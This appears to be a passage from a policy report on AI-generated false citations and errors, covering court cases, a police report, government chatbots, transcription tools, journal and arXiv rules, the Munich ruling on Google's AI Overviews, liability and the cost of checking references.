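In all of these American court cases, the opposing party had a reason to check the citations, because showing that a cited case does not exist is one of the easiest ways to defeat a brief. Legal citations are also unusually simple to check, since judgments have standard references and are stored in searchable databases. The judge then has to address the objection, often in a public decision that Charlotin can find.

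The Birmingham advisory group had almost none of this. Its members included the council and the police, but nobody whose job was to argue for the Maccabi supporters. The police report mixed public facts with confidential intelligence, so an outsider could not have checked all of it even with a copy. The members regarded the police as the experts on disorder. The committee understood that the members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation, but still faulted them for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence.

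Comparing the 2,334 court decisions with the handful of known government reports that contain invented sources therefore does not show where people are more careless. Courts may find and record a much larger share of their errors.

An office can borrow part of the method by assigning a colleague to challenge a document before it goes out. In Birmingham, that person could have asked for the source of each claim against the supporters, looked up the West Ham match and telephoned Amsterdam. A colleague has less to gain than an opponent in a lawsuit and may not want to embarrass a senior officer, so the task needs to be formally assigned, with time set aside for it.

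Court cases do not always have an opposing party who can check the other side's citations. Some orders are uncontested, some parties cannot afford a lawyer, and a person without one may not know how to look up a case. In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that the winning side had written. Judges can check citations themselves, but Bloomberg Government describes courts that already have backlogs and too few judges.

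### Advice and case notes

Many of the self-represented people in Charlotin's database were, in effect, members of the public who had received bad legal advice. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that they often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer. A false answer can harm them more than it harms a lawyer. In a 2023 case in Maine, a self-represented litigant cited two invented cases, and the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal costs. Advice can also be harmful without containing anything invented. Hicks mentions arguments that subtly hurt the client, which searching for case names will not reveal.

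A chatbot on a government website carries more authority than a general one, because people reasonably assume that the department stands behind its answers. Few independent studies have measured how often such chatbots are wrong. One is the Auditor General of Canada's 2025 audit of the Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres, in which auditors asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions. It answered two correctly.

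Six questions are far too few for a reliable rate, and Charlie's two correct answers are consistent with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Charlie also dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so its wrong answers may not have been hallucinations in the sense used here. The audit still provides a useful comparison, because the agency's human staff correctly answered only 17% of the auditors' general questions about personal taxes. A department deciding whether to offer a chatbot should compare it with its existing service, using the same questions, rather than with a perfect adviser.

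Errors in advice are hard to detect because people usually ask when they do not know the answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she cannot claim a benefit, she may never apply, leaving no refusal to appeal and no file to audit. A count of complaints will therefore miss many of the most harmful answers. Testers who already know the right answers, as the Canadian auditors did, can find them.

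Case notes have a similar weakness, because the person they describe seldom reads them. Police forces already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, take notes and transcribe speech, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). Doctors and social workers use similar tools. If a tool adds a threat or a symptom that nobody mentioned, the next official to open the file may assume the person said it.

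For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. In about 1% of the transcripts, Whisper added whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these additions, 38% were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or a false association. They were more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder, partly because their speech contained longer pauses.

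The one per cent rate is for short segments, and an interview with a family may contain hundreds of them, so the risk of an error somewhere in the transcript is higher. However, Koenecke and colleagues tested a 2023 version of Whisper on research recordings, not on social workers' visits or medical consultations, and newer tools may do better. A note-taking tool usually also has a second model that summarises the transcript, and this model can add further errors. The safest time to check the notes is straight after the conversation, while the professional still remembers it, and the recording should be kept until then. After a West Midlands Police officer threw away his handwritten notes of the call with the Dutch police, inspectors could no longer establish what the Dutch had said.

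### Errors wrongly blamed on AI

False citations do not always come from a model. Newsroom America reports that a database of AI failures included *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska case with fictitious citations, although the lawyer had expressly denied using generative AI to write the passage and the court had not established that AI was responsible. Anyone who uses the database to count AI failures will therefore include a case in which AI was not shown to be the cause.

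Charlotin's database also includes some decisions in which somebody alleged AI use without confirmation, and he calls including them a judgement call. One early entry concerns an Australian, Mr Nash, who represented himself in an appeal and cited authorities that did not exist. The court said only that he might have had help, "including, perhaps, from an artificial intelligence program". Vaquill found that, of 587 American entries involving lawyers, 321 listed the AI tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". A court can often reasonably infer AI use from the type of error, but the inference is weaker evidence than an admission.

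Lee warns that his 100 entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI, behaved dishonestly or committed misconduct. Quoting the total as "100 AI hallucinations" omits this warning.

An organisation's denial that it used AI can be wrong even when made in good faith, as Guildford's apparently was. An organisation may also be tempted to blame AI for its own exaggeration, because that sounds better than admitting it. In the Birmingham report, Copilot accounts for the West Ham match, but somebody in the force turned a remark about Paris into a claim about 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. An inquiry that stopped at Copilot would have missed the second error. To establish the cause, an investigator needs the prompt and the reply, the draft's version history or an admission from the person who wrote it. Without any of these, the accurate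 database entry is "false citation, cause unknown".

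## Rules, contracts and liability

Universities, publishers, courts and governments had rules about accuracy long before chatbots, and most of their newer rules on AI repeat an old one, that whoever signs a document is responsible for its contents. The rules differ mainly in when they take effect. Guidance applies before anyone uses a chatbot, disclosure and screening apply when an author submits a document, and penalties apply after someone finds a false reference.

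### Guidance before use

Guidance usually covers which tasks people may give a model and what they must check afterwards. Canada's federal guide on generative AI, first issued in 2023, treats writing an invitation to a team event as low-risk and running a chatbot for the public as high-risk, and it makes employees responsible for the accuracy of what they produce. The British government's 2025 AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control at the right stages". Under Harvard's 2023 guidelines, anyone who publishes AI-generated material is responsible for it and should review it first. The University of Sydney separates supervised assessments, where teachers can rule out AI, from open ones, where students may use it.

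Managers, teachers and disciplinary boards enforce these rules. A principle such as "meaningful human control" is hard to enforce because it leaves open who should look up the sources and when. General reminders probably don't help much either. In the experiment described earlier, medical students adopted a chatbot's diagnosis about as often with a warning as without one.

Clear guidance can make a later penalty easier to defend. A Swedish student whose suspension the courts overturned had argued that no clear rule prohibited ChatGPT. A written rule would have removed that argument, though it would not have proved that the student intended to deceive.

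### Disclosure rules

Most scientific journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in PNAS in February 2026, covers the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them (70%) required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could identify. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. Authors usually have to include it in the methods section or the acknowledgements, and editors are responsible for enforcing the rule.

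He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their main method uses the wording of abstracts to estimate the share of such text across a large group of papers, without identifying which papers contain it. The share rose from 2023 onwards, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, or about one in a thousand, that disclosed help from AI with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Even then, they estimate, only about one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. Two thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with a policy. Since 70% of journals had one, that is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference, though those journals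 may not have published 70% of the papers searched.

The study's title overstates how far the policies failed. Of the journals that required disclosure, 96.8% allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing, so a rise in AI-assisted writing does not in itself break their rules. He and Bu could not tell whether AI had polished a sentence or invented it. They also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in the sample.

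He and Bu did not check any references, so their study provides even less evidence about false ones. Whether an author discloses using ChatGPT does not show whether they verified its output. The study does suggest that authors widely ignore a rule when nobody can tell whether they have followed it. A rule that every reference must be real is much easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, because an editor can look up a reference but usually cannot prove that an author used a model.

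Clearer wording in publishers' AI policies might help a little. In *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, Bradford quotes Glynn, a critic of the study, who wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends. But He and Bu suggest that authors also don't disclose AI use because they fear reviewers will think less of their work, and clearer wording would not remove that fear.

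### Checks at submission

Several publishers now screen reference lists when a manuscript arrives. The open-access publisher Frontiers built its own tool. Its head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags possible problems with references in about 5% of manuscripts, but that not all of the flagged references are faulty. The tool also looks for irrelevant and retracted works, so the 5% is not a rate of hallucination. IOP Publishing runs Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. The French research agency CNRS gives its scientists a free checker, bibCheck, to help them find false references before an editor does.

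Screening programs also flag genuine works, so editors have to look up each flagged work by hand and decide what to do about it. The evidence that screening is effective is encouraging but limited, and comes mainly from Grounded AI's own comparison of submissions with published papers, described earlier.

Some courts ask for a statement about the use of AI in filings. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not drafted a filing with generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a legal database. The Federal Court of Canada asks for a declaration at the start of any document that contains AI-generated content. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Texas decided against a rule similar to Starr's. American lawyers already vouch for their legal arguments when they sign a filing.

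A judge can fine a lawyer for signing a false certificate, but could usually fine the same lawyer just for citing an invented case. The certificate is probably most useful as a timely reminder. It is also more specific than most AI guidance, because it names the check to make and the sources to use. The counts of court cases given earlier do not separate courts that require a certificate from those that don't, so they cannot show whether it helps.

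### Penalties after discovery

The consequences of submitting a hallucinated reference depend heavily on where the author sends the paper. Most of the responses below come from Naddaf and Quill.

| Where | What may follow |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | It withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | They may reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
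| Wiley | It may ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | The editor rejects the work and does not allow the authors to resubmit it |
| ICLR 2026 (AI conference) | The organisers rejected the manuscript |
| arXiv | It may suspend the authors for a year |

Once a paper is in print, publishers usually choose between a correction and a retraction. The dental paper that cited a garbled version of Guillaume Cabanac's preprint was corrected in March 2026, two months after he reported it on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. One of its authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the error did not affect the conclusions. Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. The company's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that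 a correction is enough when authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. He said that such references more often indicate wider problems.

#### The arXiv suspension

The best-known penalty is arXiv's. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced on X that authors who had plainly not checked a model's output would face a one-year ban. After the ban, arXiv would accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. According to his post, reproduced by FlowingData (2026), the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a hallucinated reference or a chatbot comment left in the text, for example a note asking the author to fill in a table with the real numbers. The Next Web reports that a moderator must find the evidence and a section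 chair must confirm it.

The rule may be milder in practice. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that the peer-review requirement applies "in a number of cases" and typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers. He also said that when arXiv decides whom to suspend, it usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and punish the member at fault, though arXiv may also suspend that person.

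Enforcement is the weak point, as the headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and that these led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month, but the total rose to about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit affects prolific authors, not necessarily careless ones, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the ban works, but it does leave the same volunteers with more papers to check.

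The standard of proof will also let many false references through. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv is a statistical total, but a ban requires proof about a particular paper. The error caused by a website's "cite" button showed that a title nobody can find is not always proof. A high standard is right for a penalty this severe, but arXiv will mostly catch authors who left the most obvious traces. The ban might still deter others, and a fall in arXiv's rate of fabricated references after May 2026 would be some evidence of that.

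### Contracts with suppliers

A public body that buys a report can set its own terms. Newfoundland and Labrador's tender documents now require bidders to disclose how they plan to use AI. In Britain, the Cabinet Office provides sample questions for tenders. In one, bidders state whether they used AI to write the bid and, if so, confirm that they have checked the answers for accuracy.

The buyer enforces such clauses, and He and Bu's results give reason not to expect too much of them. A bidder describes its plans months before an analyst with a deadline decides whether to ask a chatbot for references. Disclosure does help the buyer know which questions to ask when the draft arrives.

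A contract can go further than a journal's policy because the buyer controls the payment. It could require the supplier to name the person who checked the references, provide a copy of the relevant page for each one, and accept a fixed deduction for every source that does not exist. Before approving the invoice, an official could then check a random sample of claims against those pages. Deloitte refunded part of its Australian fee only after academics and a newspaper had exposed the errors. A fixed deduction in the contract would at least have let the department know how much it was owed.

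### The Munich ruling on Google

None of these rules applies to the company whose model produced the error. In May 2026 a German court held Google responsible in a case about its AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that appear with its search results.

In January 2026, a search for the publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an Overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. The Overview confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

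The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used, so the companies used its online form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The court held Google directly liable for the Overview because the text was Google's own. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law treats a search engine that lists other people's pages differently, as an indirect participant that is liable only if it fails to act after someone points out an obvious violation.

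The court gave three main reasons, which PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out in English. First, the Overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings. Second, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and the judges gave this the most weight. Third, the publishers might have had no legal remedy except against Google, because they could not have sued the owners of the linked pages for claims those owners had never made.

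Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, whose front pages must not mislead people who read no further. The judges added that an AI Overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. The court left open whether Google must check an Overview before anyone objects, because the publishers in this case had complained.

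German courts have reached different results on AI search summaries. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the case because the summary was not false. On 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and competition claims over AI search results. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, reports the court's reasoning that users understand such texts as summaries of other websites, and finds this approach closer to how search works in practice. The Berlin and Munich rulings do not strictly conflict, because only the Munich case concerned a company's reputation. A third case, from Hamm, may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno's conclusion that any company offering such a system to the public "now owns what that system says" is therefore premature.

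The Munich ruling protects people and companies that are the subject of false claims generated by a model. It does not help an official who copies such a claim into a briefing, because the official has also made the statement. The same reasoning could count against a public body whose chatbot invents a rule about benefits. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about fares from its website chatbot. It rejected the airline's argument that he could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site.

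### Who should answer for an error

More than one party can be responsible for the same false reference.

| Party | What it answers for | Usual consequence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author who signs | Every statement and reference | A failing mark, rejection, suspension or fine | May not have compiled the references |
| Institution | Documents and chatbots that carry its name | Correction, withdrawal or a court challenge | May not have assigned the checking to anyone |
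| Contractor | Whatever the contract promises | Correction or refund | The client may not notice the error |
| Model's provider | In the Munich ruling, false claims that harm others | An order to stop | Little help to users who repeat the error |

The argument for holding the author strictly responsible is largely practical. The person who signs is often the last one who can stop a false reference, and looking it up takes minutes. Strict responsibility also spares editors and judges from having to investigate who used which tool. Dietterich adds that if authors did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Readers can look up a reference, but they have to take much of the data on trust. His inference is convincing when a chatbot's instructions are still in the text, but much weaker when one reference out of 60 has the wrong title.

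The argument against is that junior staff often do the work that goes wrong. An intern and a law clerk used AI for the two withdrawn federal court orders, and a doctoral student used it for the Hong Kong paper. Juniors work to deadlines that others set, sometimes with tools their employer has urged them to use. An organisation that punishes only the drafter can leave everything else unchanged, including a review process in which nobody was responsible for checking references. Harsh penalties may also encourage people to hide their use of AI, which few disclose as it is. arXiv's ban treats co-authors alike, but losing a year probably harms a doctoral student more than an established professor.

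Strict responsibility is fairer when it falls on the person who signs a document rather than the person who drafts it. A supervisor who might have to give up a post over a student's references, as the professor in Hong Kong did, has a good reason to give students time to check them or to check them personally. This works less well for a minister or head of department who signs hundreds of documents and cannot read every source. Their institution should name a checker for each document and pay for the hours, and if it did neither, it should take responsibility for the error.

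### What full checking costs

The estimate below is for a report with 60 references, each supporting one claim. It assumes that the checker understands the subject and has access to a good library, and that an hour of staff time costs £40, including pension and overheads. The times are also assumptions.

| Task | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each reference | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
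| Search further for those that are hard to find | 3 at 10 minutes | 6 at 15 minutes | 12 at 20 minutes |
| Find each passage and compare it with the claim | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total time | 6.5 hours | 15.5 hours | 32 hours |
| Total cost | £260 | £620 | £1,280 |

The times in the quick column are plausible. The postgraduates who checked about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues' test spent about ten hours, or roughly five minutes a claim, but software had already picked out the claims. Old books, foreign-language sources and long government reports would take longer to check, closer to the times in the slow column. The estimate excludes time spent correcting errors or waiting for library loans.

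Even the slow version of checking adds little to the cost of a large consultancy report. At A$200 an hour, 32 hours would cost A$6,400, or about 1.5% of the roughly A$440,000 that Deloitte charged the Australian department. For a policy officer with a week to write a briefing, two days of checking takes up a large share of the time, and a manager who requires it has to allow for it in the deadline.

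In the middle column, confirming that all 60 works exist takes three and a half hours and costs £140. Reading the passages takes the other 12 hours. Software mostly speeds up the first part. If a program confirmed 40 of the references in about a minute and left the other 20, including the six difficult ones, it would save about 80 minutes of the 15.5 hours.

Better notes would save more. A writer who has read a source can record the page number and copy the relevant sentence in well under a minute. If these notes cut the time for comparing each claim with its source from 12 minutes to five, the total would fall to eight and a half hours, or £340. The checker could also start with the references that lack notes, since the writer may never have opened those sources.
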